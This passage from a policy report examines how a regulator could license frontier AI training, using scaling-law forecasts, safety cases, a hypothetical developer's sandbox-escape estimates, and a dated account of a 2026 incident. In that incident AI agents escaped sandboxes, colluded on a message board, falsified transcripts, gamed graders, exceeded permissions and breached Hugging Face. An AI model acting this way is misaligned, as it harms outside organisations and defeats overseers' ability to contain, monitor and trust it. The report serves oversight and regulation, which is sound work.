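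Loss tends to fall along a smooth curve as developers add weights and data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted this equation, known as a scaling law:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data. The fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406, B = 411, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Aldermere's first model had 500 billion weights and 20 trillion tokens, so the equation gives

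L = 1.69 + 0.043 + 0.077 = 1.81.

For its successor, the same equation gives 1.69 + 0.034 + 0.069 = 1.79. Tripling the compute therefore lowers the loss by about 1 per cent and raises the typical probability that the model gives to the correct next token from about 16.4 to 16.6 per cent. The equation's constants come from the models and data of 2022, and a developer would fit its own.

Forecasts of loss can be very accurate. OpenAI reported in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss on a body of computer code from models that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. But an authority wants to know whether a developer's next model could help someone attack a hospital's computers, and it can't tell that from a forecast that loss will fall from, say, 1.81 to 1.79.

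Forecasting is difficult partly because useful tasks have many steps. Suppose an attack needs 20 successful steps in a row, and the model has the same independent chance of success at each. At 80 per cent per step, it completes the attack about 1 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent, it succeeds 36 per cent of the time, and at 98 per cent, 67 per cent. The ability may seem to appear suddenly even if the model improves steadily at each step. A forecaster who is wrong by three percentage points about each step could be wrong by 31 points about the attack.

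Several studies have measured the error in forecasts of test scores. *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?* (Owen, 2024) used published results from models spanning five orders of magnitude in compute to test how well smaller models' scores predict those of larger ones. When the larger models used ten times as much compute, forecasts of the average score on a set of difficult tasks missed by about 6 percentage points, and forecasts for individual tasks missed by about 18. An authority will usually care about individual abilities, so the larger error is more relevant. If a developer forecasts a score of 40 per cent on a test of dangerous biological knowledge and the legal threshold is 50 per cent, an underestimate of typical size would put the model's actual score above the threshold.

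Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) did better in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*. They trained a series of small models using about 1 per cent of the compute of the two target models whose scores they wanted to predict. They predicted the loss on each task from model size and the amount of training data, then predicted the score from that loss. On four multiple-choice tests, their forecasts for both target models were within 2 points of the actual scores. On four others, the average error was 6.9 points. The larger of the two target models had 13 billion weights and was trained on 5 trillion tokens. This took about 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a four-hundredth of the compute for Aldermere's planned run.

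Good results may also depend on which tasks researchers choose. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed existing data and found that scores followed a simple scaling law in only 39 per cent of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to the experiment could alter the trend. Companies may have better unpublished methods, but an authority would need to see their past forecasts alongside the results before giving much weight to a new one.

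Reinforcement learning adds a difficulty, because all three studies mainly concern models that have only been pretrained. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, found that scores during reinforcement learning tended to follow an S-shaped curve, rising rapidly and then levelling off. Using a method developed through more than 400,000 chip-hours of experiments, they predicted the course of a 100,000 chip-hour run from its earlier stages. This is encouraging, but the forecast needs data from a run that has already started, and it covers problems similar to those the model is training on, not what else the model may learn to do.

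There seems to be no established scaling law for what a model will tend to do, so an authority could not safely assume that a new model will behave at least as well as its predecessor, even if it is more capable. OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after it did worse than GPT-6 Astra on tests of alignment. According to press reports quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, it was more often dishonest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it sometimes went beyond what it had permission to do.

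### Making the case for a training run

An authority needs a way to combine forecasts, security details and plans into a single decision. One option is a safety case, which other industries use for nuclear plants and aircraft. The UK AI Safety Institute defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment, and Anthropic has adopted this definition. Anthropic's researchers think the conclusion should ideally be an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe, and that a full case could run to hundreds of pages.

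Much of the literature focuses on deployment. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), for example, defines safety cases as arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also covers development, in which it includes training and fine-tuning.

In his 2024 paper, Belfield proposed reaching this point gradually. Companies would first notify the government of planned runs. Later they might have to submit a structured case that a run was acceptably safe, with evidence about expected capabilities, risks and security, and plans for testing. Independent assessors could comment on this case. Eventually regulators might have to approve particular runs, as they already do for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. As under any licence, the developer would have to show that the risks were low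 enough. Belfield does not say what level that is, and an authority would have to decide this before it could refuse applications consistently.

In September 2026, after several incidents involving its agents, OpenAI published guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, that propose requiring structured safety documentation "before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, the guidelines don't cover internal or external deployment. They don't appear to cover pretraining either.

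The technical part of the documentation covers alignment, containment and monitoring. For alignment, developers review the training tasks and adjust the graders so the model doesn't earn high scores by cheating. They also track how often the model recognises it is being tested. Containment means keeping the model inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and having people or other models try to break out of it. Monitoring means watching what agents do during training and pausing the run automatically if nobody responds to a serious alert in time.

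Under the guidelines, a different member of staff also writes a dissenting report, looking for flaws in the safety case and estimating the risk independently, according to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese press account by 卜. The training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. All of them work for the company that wants to train the model. An authority could ask for the dissenting report as part of the application, although its author might write more cautiously knowing that a regulator would read it.

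thezvi called the guidelines a good list to aim for but doubted that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. One reason to share this doubt is that a list of safeguards is not yet an argument that they are enough. The developer also has to show how likely each one is to fail, and whether the same cause could make several fail together.

By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from one stage to the next. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company relies more on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it is less certain of a model's alignment, and trains frontier models without live internet access. An application to begin reinforcement learning would probably have to rest mostly on such safeguards. Since nobody can reliably forecast how the model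 will behave, the developer has to show that it could contain a model that behaved badly.

### Aldermere's application

Suppose Aldermere has finished pretraining its new model and wants to begin reinforcement learning on programming and network-security tasks. The model will make 2 million attempts at these tasks inside sandboxes. Aldermere claims that the expected number of harmful escapes over the whole run is no more than 0.05. A harmful escape is one in which an agent gets out of its sandbox and damages somebody else's computers before staff can stop it.

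It offers three pieces of evidence. In an earlier training run, about one attempt in 10,000 included a serious effort to leave the sandbox, which would mean 200 such efforts this time. Aldermere then told its best existing model to break out, and it failed 600 times out of 600. When something never happens in n independent trials, a common rule of thumb puts the upper limit on its probability at about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence, so the escape rate is probably below 0.5 per cent per effort. Finally, the monitoring system caught and stopped 95 per cent of staged escapes before they could do damage. The calculation is

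200 × 0.005 × 0.05 = 0.05.

An expected 0.05 harmful escapes means roughly a 1 in 20 chance of at least one. That risk might well be enough for an authority to refuse, depending on how much damage an escape could do. Aldermere could also reduce the risk by cutting the cluster off from outside networks altogether.

The assumption most likely to fail is that the new model will be no better at escaping than the old one. Aldermere is training it on network security, so it should improve during the run. If it succeeded in 10 per cent of its attempts instead of 0.5 per cent, there would be 20 escapes, and one of them would probably get past the monitoring. The figure of one attempt in 10,000 is also doubtful, because it comes from a different model. And if an agent that escaped could also disable the monitor, the two failure rates would not be independent, so multiplying them would be wrong.

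The authority could approve the start on condition that Aldermere repeats the escape test with the latest checkpoint before training begins and after each tenth of the planned computation. The checkpoint would attack a sealed copy of the sandbox, and if it got out even once, Aldermere would have to pause the run and report the result. The Indian Express quotes OpenAI recommending a similar use of checkpoints to find gaps in security. At $2 per chip-hour, keeping 60,000 chips idle during a pause would cost about $2.9 million a day. Aldermere could avoid most of this cost by continuing to train while it runs the tests, but it would then be training a model that might already be able to escape.

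The condition would give the authority evidence about the model Aldermere was actually training, but some uncertainty would remain. Another 600 attempts without an escape would again show only that the escape rate was probably below 0.5 per cent, and a model that detected the test might perform below its ability.

### What the authority can decide in advance

Before a run begins, an authority can establish where the chips are, who owns them, how well the developer protects them and how much computation it has planned. It can examine the data if the developer provides access. It can find out whether agents will have a route to the internet, who will test the model, and who has the power to stop the run. All of these facts exist when the developer applies, though some may change later.

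Forecasts of loss and average test scores mainly help an authority decide how closely to examine an application. They can't establish that a model will lack a particular dangerous ability. The authority can address that ability, the model's tendencies, and the strength of the safeguards against this particular model only through conditions that it checks as training proceeds. Company policies reflect the same limits. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that developers typically schedule evaluations during training and before and after deployment, when there is a model to test.

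Pretraining and reinforcement learning therefore call for somewhat different decisions. During pretraining the model mostly predicts text and normally has no tools, so the main danger is that someone will steal it. An authority could base much of its decision on security, which it can inspect beforehand. In reinforcement learning the model may act on other computers, so the decision depends much more on containment and monitoring. By then the authority can also test the base model. These differences are a good reason to license the two stages separately, even though repeated applications would delay Aldermere.

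The authority can decide in advance what will happen if a later test goes badly. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes commitments by developers to have certain protections in place if a model has a certain capability, and to delay development or deployment if they aren't. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, requires safeguards during development if a model reaches the company's "Critical" level of capability, regardless of plans for release. The authority could make such a commitment a condition of the licence, specifying the test, the result that triggers a pause, and the evidence the developer needs to resume.

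It would be better to agree on these terms before the run. Once Aldermere has spent hundreds of millions of dollars and has 60,000 chips waiting, it will have a strong incentive to argue that a worrying result is a flaw in the test. But the authority may choose the wrong test, because it is writing the condition before anyone knows what the model can do. A licence would therefore need to let the authority add tests during the run if the developer or its evaluators find something unexpected.

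## What an authority would need to know during training, internal use and release

A developer that gets a licence in January may have a rather different model by June. It will have trained the model further, connected it to new tools and probably started using it internally. To keep the licence up to date, the authority would need regular information about these changes and a rule for deciding which are serious enough to justify reopening its decision.

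### Why a permission goes out of date

Each checkpoint is a slightly different model, so a test result becomes less informative as training continues. During reinforcement learning, developers also add new environments (sets of tasks with tools and a grader), and a model can learn unintended habits from a faulty one. This happened before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI later reviewed the records of a training run behind the model mainly responsible and found that the model had probed the computer systems around it increasingly often as the run went on. In some tasks the model lacked the tools it needed, and the grader rewarded it for workarounds OpenAI had not intended. Nobody had decided to make this change, so a duty to report decisions would not have revealed it.

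A model can also do more with better tools or more computing time, even if its weights do not change. A model with a 2 per cent chance of breaking into a test system on each independent attempt has an 87 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. OpenAI let some of the agents in its July tests reason for far longer than its products allow, and agents that worked for longer were more likely to join in the unauthorised activity.

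Kwon and Casper write that for internal work, companies often use versions of a model that comply with any request, and may give them new permissions to read private code, run programs or start training runs. Staff can retrain an internal model or change what it is connected to at any time because no customers depend on a stable version. Outside users and journalists, who might notice a fault in a public product, never see the internal model.

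OpenAI never intended to release the research model that led the attack on Hugging Face, so a release licence would not have covered it. A rule for models in extensive internal use might not have covered it either, because only a small number of OpenAI's staff used it. Kwon and Casper point out that California and New York use the word "extensively" without defining it.

### Defining a material change

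The EU's code of practice requires developers to reassess a model when its capabilities change materially, but Kwon and Casper note that developers decide what "material" means. A licence needs a firmer definition. It could define a change as material if the authority might have refused the licence or attached different conditions had it known of the change when granting it.

"Change" here includes both what the developer does and what it discovers, and it covers the model's sandbox, monitoring and uses as well as its weights. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) supports this broad definition. The panel, which the UN General Assembly established, concluded that the governance problem was moving from models to agents.

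The definition makes developers guess what the authority would have thought, so the licence should also list events that developers must always report. The list might include training in a new area of risk, a new route to outside networks, a tenfold increase in computing time per task, the removal of a safeguard, and permission for the model to start training runs. The developer would also repeat the relevant test, and the authority would decide whether the result undermined the safety case.

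Aldermere can serve as a test. Its safety case for reinforcement learning put the expected number of harmful escapes at 0.05, assuming 200 serious attempts to escape the sandbox.

1. Aldermere trains the model for an hour to give shorter answers. This takes about 9 × 10²² FLOP, a two-thousandth of the compute for pretraining. The change is not material if a quick test shows that the model still refuses dangerous requests. The small amount of compute doesn't settle the question, because brief training can also remove refusals.

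2. Aldermere leaves the weights alone but lets each agent work twenty times as long. Serious efforts to leave the sandbox rise from one attempt in 10,000 to one in 1,000, so there are now 2,000 of them and 0.5 expected harmful escapes. This is clearly material.

3. Aldermere rebuilds the server from which its agents download software. This looks like routine maintenance, but OpenAI rebuilt a similar server on 5 and 6 July, and its agents had found a new way through it to the internet by 8 July. Aldermere's escape tests used the old server, so the authority would have wanted new ones. The change is material, although another 600 attempts without an escape might settle the matter without a new application.

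### The Hugging Face incident in order

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit weaknesses in software. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability and relied on sandboxes to contain them. Agents escaped the sandboxes, exchanged information on an improvised message board and broke into Hugging Face. Three outside researchers counted roughly 1,200 agents on the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The researchers thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

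The dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did or understood |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Agents in training runs began leaving messages for one another on an internal server | An internal team saw some of this activity around 26 May |
| 26 May | Agents used the server to reach the internet without permission | The same team saw instances of forbidden internet access |
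| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert | Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and the message board; on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Responders investigated a server failure that heavy agent activity had caused | They found that agents had gained administrator control, and took the server offline |
| 6–7 July | A rebuilt server came online | OpenAI reported a flaw to the software's maker and resumed cyber tests |
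| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again and set up a new message board | The tests continued |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems | OpenAI did not yet know |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a breach | OpenAI contacted it as a customer |
| 19–20 July | Another alert led to an investigation | OpenAI connected its agents to the breach, told Hugging Face and stopped the tests |
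| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly | The investigation continued |

OpenAI first described the message board publicly at a security conference on 5 August, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI explains in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first saw the incident mainly as a security matter, and later understood that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks.

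The UN panel's brief gives a similar account of May. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) summarises the brief as finding that engineers saw some unauthorised traffic that month but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. This is only weak confirmation, because the panel relied on the companies' disclosures, wider research and the review by Wijk and colleagues, which did not cover the earlier training incidents or OpenAI's response.

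Official investigators may find out more about who knew what. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) lists inquiries by a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general.

### Where the signals got lost

A warning can fail to reach an authority because nobody recorded it, nobody understood the record, or the people who understood it didn't tell anyone who could act.

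OpenAI could reconstruct events months later because it had recorded a great deal. Wijk and colleagues found, however, that a small fraction of the relevant communication was missing from their data. They also found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts assessed, though only on a small scale. OpenAI reported that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive. The two accounts may concern different records, but either way a licence should require a copy of the logs that agents cannot alter.

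Understanding the records was a bigger problem. OpenAI already had automated systems that checked models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it used them mainly on internal coding and less on research. Anthropic had unread records too. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, it went back over about 141,000 transcripts from its own tests after OpenAI's public disclosure. It found three cases, and later a fourth, of its models gaining unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. If each incident appeared in a single transcript, a random sample of 1,000 would have had less than a 3 per cent chance of including any of the four. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reported that the evaluations dated back to April and that Anthropic disclosed the breaches on 30 July. Some of the evidence may therefore have gone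 unread for about three months.

OpenAI also failed to pass on what some of its staff knew to the leaders responsible for incident response. Responders had linked the 27 June alert to the message board, but those leaders were unaware of the board or its significance when the company dealt with the server on 5 and 6 July. They could have told an authority only about a compromised server, even though colleagues knew that agents were cooperating across tests.

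These failures can be hard to tell apart from outside. An AI agent's access to an Australian government portal in June 2026, for example, also came to light only after a delay. Such a delay might mean that the developer had no record, misread the record, or understood it and waited. An incident report should therefore give the dates when the event happened, when staff first saw evidence of it, and when somebody understood what it meant.

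### Which report would have arrived in time

If a licence had required OpenAI to report certain events within 24 hours, the result would have depended on which event triggered the deadline. Existing laws generally allow more time.

| What the developer must report | When the clock starts | When the report arrives | Timing relative to the break-in on 11 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents that staff see crossing a boundary meant to contain them | About 26 May | About 27 May | 45 days before |
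| An alert that staff trace to agents acting outside their test | 27 June | 28 June | 13 days before |
| Agents' takeover of one of the developer's own systems | 5 July | 6 July | 5 days before |
| Harm to an outside organisation, once the developer knows its agents may be responsible | 20 July | 21 July | 10 days after |

Under a harm-based reporting rule, the authority would have learned nothing before the public did. A quarterly summary for April to June, due two weeks after the end of the quarter, would have arrived on 14 July, the day after the attack ended. Harm-based rules also leave out near misses. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, OpenAI disclosed on 18 November that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient but had never run them.

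The boundary rule would have given the most warning, but it might also produce more reports than an authority could read. OpenAI found that most cheating during training consisted of looking up answers on public websites or in a program's version history. Urgent reports could be required only when an agent reaches a network, an account or other agents that the developer has closed to it, and other events could go into a monthly log. Reporting wouldn't then depend on whether the company classed an event as a security fault or as misalignment, which OpenAI took some time to work out.

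An authority might have made the same mistake as the on-call staff in June and let the tests continue. The takeover on 5 July was harder to dismiss. If the licence had forbidden OpenAI to resume testing until it had explained how the agents took control and whether they were communicating, the tests would probably not have restarted on 7 July. A boundary rule combined with such a hold seems the best answer for this incident, although harmless faults would occasionally lead to idle days.

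Reports from one developer can also warn the others. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI observes, in its summary of its brief *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern. If OpenAI had reported to an authority in late May, the authority could have asked Anthropic to search its transcripts about eight weeks before OpenAI's public disclosure prompted Anthropic to do so.

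### Conditions for a continuing licence

Scheduled tests should follow the amount of training as well as the calendar. Suppose Aldermere's reinforcement learning takes 20 days and the licence requires a test after each tenth of the run, so there is a new checkpoint every two days. If a full evaluation takes five days and one team does them in turn, the team can finish only three of the ten during the run, because the first checkpoint isn't ready until the second day. Each result describes a model that is at least five days old. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that developers publish the time they take to build alongside the time they take to check. For Aldermere, the authority might settle for a short test of escape and dangerous skills at every checkpoint, with full evaluations at the middle and the end. It would also need monthly tests after training stopped, because staff can add tools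 to a finished model.

The incident log should be detailed enough for the authority to look for causes. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, the evaluation organisation METR says investigators should establish which models took part, what safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning developed and whether agents deceived people or colluded. They should also ask whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour. Nguyen and colleagues warn that investigators who concentrate on the model's behaviour can end up building the company's defence for it, so the log should also record who designed the test, who switched off safeguards and who decided to resume.

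Developers sometimes have good reasons to switch safeguards off, as OpenAI did to measure what its models could do. The licence could allow this if the developer recorded the change in advance and strengthened containment to compensate. The authority would have to check several layers of protection at once. The UN panel found that network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response had all failed, according to a passage quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*.

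To judge the extent of internal use, the authority would need to know how many agents are running, how long they work, what they are permitted to do and how much of their work people check. Suppose Aldermere runs 5,000 agents for ten hours a day, or 50,000 agent-hours. If 20 reviewers each read logs for six hours a day, and each hour of reading covers ten agent-hours, they check 1,200 agent-hours, or 2.4 per cent of the total. The authority would probably learn more about Aldermere's control over its agents from this percentage than from the number of staff who use the model.

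AI-led research should have a separate entry, because a faulty model could pass its faults on to its successor. The developer would report whether the model chooses experiments, writes the tasks and graders for the next model, or changes the software that monitors it, and which of these decisions a person approves. Kwon and Casper note that OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, so developers may soon have much more to report in this entry.

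The licence also has to specify who can stop the work and when they must. Rosenbacke and colleagues want developers to name a person with the authority to stop a system, and to show that somebody has used or tested the stop under independent observation. Naming someone would not have been enough on 27 June, when the on-call staff looked at the evidence and saw no need to stop. The licence should therefore list results, such as any escape from the sandbox, that require a pause whatever the person on duty thinks.

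OpenAI has since adopted such a rule. Its most severe alerts now page staff at any hour, and the company expects them to pause the activity unless they confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. At Hugging Face, the agents went from running code on one part of the system to having administrative access across several clusters in under 13 hours. An authority that receives reports within 24 hours could not have intervened in that time, so the person who can stop the activity has to work for the developer and act without waiting for permission.

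A developer also needs to know what it has to stop. By 23 July OpenAI staff had reported shutting down all work involving the research model's family, but they later found another checkpoint, which they shut down on 29 July. An up-to-date list of checkpoints and running copies would make a stop order much easier to carry out.

These conditions give developers a reason not to look too hard for problems. Wijk and colleagues acknowledged that their worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders to investigate had affected some of their judgements in drafting. The problem would be worse for a licensing authority, because a developer could lose its licence by reporting honestly. The authority could treat a first incident leniently and penalise missing logs and late reports more heavily, but it could hardly overlook repeated escapes just because the developer reported each one promptly.

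### What release adds

Release produces evidence that internal tests can't, because many more people use the model for many more purposes. Suppose a model does something harmful in one task out of a million. A test of 10,000 tasks has about a 1 per cent chance of revealing the fault, but if users give the model 50 million tasks a day, the fault will occur about 50 times a day. The authority would need regular reports of such failures and of misuse, including what the users were attempting, how the developer noticed and how long it took to respond.

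A released model usually has safeguards that research models lack. In preliminary experiments after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI gave a model the instructions and software of its commercial coding product. The model's tendency to attack systems outside its task fell to less than 1 per cent of its level in the research setting. OpenAI also found that a second model, which reviews risky actions before they happen, would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. These results suggest that internal use can be riskier than public use of the same model. But OpenAI ran the experiments itself, and they don't show how well the safeguards work against users who want the model to misbehave. After release, an authority could ask how often people get past the safeguards and which customers have a version with fewer of them.

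While a developer runs the model on its own computers, it can suspend a user, repair a safeguard or withdraw the model. The developer loses that control when it publishes the weights, because anyone can then copy them, remove the safeguards and train the model further in private. The developer no longer sees most misuse, and the authority can't retrieve the copies by revoking the licence. Before allowing publication, the authority would need to know what a capable attacker could do with the model by modifying it. To find out, evaluators would have to remove the safeguards and train the model for harmful tasks.

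The authority could also require the developer to run the model only on its own computers for the first several months of release, so that the authority sees some misuse reports before the weights are published. Theft of the weights has the same effect as publication, and a stolen old checkpoint may be as dangerous as the released model, so the security conditions should last for as long as the developer keeps any copy.

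## Legal duties to give information

Almost every condition described so far depends on the developer giving the authority information it might prefer to withhold. A licensing law therefore has to make withholding information worse for the developer than disclosing it. The EU, California, New York and Illinois already require some disclosure, though mostly when a model goes on sale or after an incident has hurt somebody.

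### Why a developer may hold back

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) describes several reasons why a developer that intends no harm may still disclose little. A test report that predicts an accident may later help a victim's lawyers show that the company knew of the danger. Details of a new model may reach competitors. A company that reports its failures may also look less safe than a rival that reports nothing, so each company would want some assurance that the others will report too. Kolt and colleagues also warn that a duty to disclose test results may discourage rigorous testing, since a company has no results to disclose from tests it never ran.

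Delay is probably the most immediate worry once a licence is at stake. If a disclosure leads the authority to ask questions for two weeks while Aldermere's chips stand idle, the company loses about $40 million.

Developers can also mislead without lying. Suppose Aldermere tests whether three successive checkpoints can escape from a sandbox, with 600 attempts each. The two older checkpoints never escape, and the newest escapes four times. Aldermere can truthfully report four escapes in 1,800 attempts, or 0.22 per cent, although the rate for the model it is training is 0.67 per cent. The safety case uses 200 escape attempts and a 5 per cent monitoring failure rate. With those figures, the pooled rate gives 0.022 expected harmful escapes, which is within the company's claimed limit of 0.05. The newest checkpoint's rate gives 0.067, which exceeds it. Staff who believe in the project could easily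 persuade themselves that the larger sample gives the better estimate.

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) assumes that developers' incentives differ from the public interest and that regulators have limited access to information. The Hugging Face incident supports the second assumption more clearly than the first, since OpenAI's own incident leaders lacked important facts.

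### What changes the incentive

A developer that cares only about money will disclose if

p × F > C,

where p is the chance that the authority discovers an omission, F is the penalty and C is the cost of disclosing. For Aldermere, C is $40 million. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, so a single fine would not be enough even if discovery were certain. The EU's maximum is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. If Aldermere's turnover is $10 billion, that comes to $300 million, and a 14 per cent chance of discovery would be enough. Lawsuits and bad publicity add to F, and a company may commit several violations at once, but the American fines still look very small beside the cost of a delay.

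Legislators in California and New York considered larger penalties than they enacted. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee records that late changes to SB 53 cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. New York's original bill allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. The final law allows up to $1 million and $3 million.

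The authority can also delay its decision until Aldermere answers a question. Withholding the answer then costs the company $2.9 million a day in idle chips, whether or not anybody finds out why it did so. But this only works for questions the authority knows to ask. If the authority asks only for the total number of escapes, Aldermere can get its licence without mentioning that all four came from the newest checkpoint.

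A ban on misleading statements could cover that omission. California, New York and Illinois forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but they exempt statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. Aldermere would probably argue that pooling the results was reasonable.

A developer would find it harder to excuse leaving out a result if an executive had certified that the application included every result that could change the decision. Chief executives of listed American companies have had to certify the companies' financial reports since 2002, and one who knowingly certifies a false report can go to prison for up to ten years. Having to sign personally gives an executive a reason to ask what the staff have left out. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act appears to require an executive's signature. Illinois requires the lead auditor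 to sign the annual audit, which is useful but puts the auditor's reputation at risk, not the developer's.

### Protection for whistleblowers

Discovery is more likely when employees can report safely. In June 2024, current and former OpenAI employees complained in an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", that AI companies had only "weak obligations" to share what they knew about risks. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee cited the letter that year in support of SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill that the governor vetoed.

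SB 53 prohibits developers from punishing or silencing a "covered employee" who tells the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. If the employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to anyone who reports through it, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter.

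The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and the legislature removed contractors from the bill. An engineer who maintained the server on which OpenAI's agents left messages in May might not have qualified. The outside evaluators whom OpenAI has since agreed to let into the company might not qualify either, because they work for somebody else. Other employees can rely on California's general whistleblower law, but it mainly protects reports of lawbreaking, and a company that keeps quiet about a near miss may not be breaking any law.

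Illinois's law and California's SB 53 both include an anonymous reporting channel, monthly updates and quarterly summaries, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes these as going beyond California's approach. The law firm notes that New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions. The state's general labour law does protect people, including some contractors, who report a substantial danger to public safety. Connecticut has passed a narrower law on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers, according to a summary of a post by the lawyer Jonathan Tam. The EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026 and extends to contractors and their staff, which makes it a better model for a licensing law.

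### What the laws require now

The three state laws share most of their wording. The table compares them with the EU's AI Act and its code of practice, which developers may sign to show that they comply.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | European Commission, through its AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency; attorney general |
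| Notice of a new model or company | Model: within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of knowing that it will | None | Company only: disclosure statement | Company only: disclosure statement from January 2027 |
| Due at release | Technical documentation, available on request; a model report under the code | Public report with summaries of risk assessments | As in California | As in California |
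| Due during internal use | Mainly the company's general safety framework, under the code | Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk, normally every three months | As in California | As in California |
| Incident deadline | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours |
| Further demands | Documents, information and access to the model | None in the act | More detail in the disclosure statement | Annual independent audit from 2028 |
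| Maximum penalty | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Reach before release | Notice can come before training; other duties less clear | Internal-use summaries and incidents | Internal-use summaries and incidents | Internal-use summaries and incidents |

The EU's notification duty comes closest to what a licensing authority would need. The Commission expects a developer to estimate training compute before a large pretraining run begins, so Aldermere would have to notify the Commission of the planned run if it meant to sell the model in Europe. The notice concerns whether the model meets the threshold and doesn't have to include a safety case. The developer can start the run without waiting for an answer.

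Under Article 91 of the Act, the Commission can also demand a developer's documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. If that isn't enough, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model or appoint experts to do so, with access through a software interface or to the source code. The Commission can fine developers for incomplete or misleading answers as well as for refusals. These enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and the Commission made its first binding requests that month.

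It is less certain how far these duties apply to a model that a company does not release. Kwon and Casper read the Act as covering models that a company puts into service for its own use, with a narrow exception for systems built solely for scientific research. But they note that the code requires a detailed report on a model only when the developer places it on the market. For an internal model, the Commission would mainly have the company's general framework and reports of any serious incidents.

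None of the state laws requires notice of a training run. Suppose Aldermere is large enough to owe the fuller duties in California, and its first model goes into internal use on 6 July, three months before release. The first three-monthly summary of risks from internal use might arrive in early October, and the public report is due at release, so the state could learn about the model in the same week as Aldermere's customers. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) also lets the developer propose a different reasonable schedule just by notifying the Office of Emergency Services in writing, whereas the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires the state office to agree to the change.

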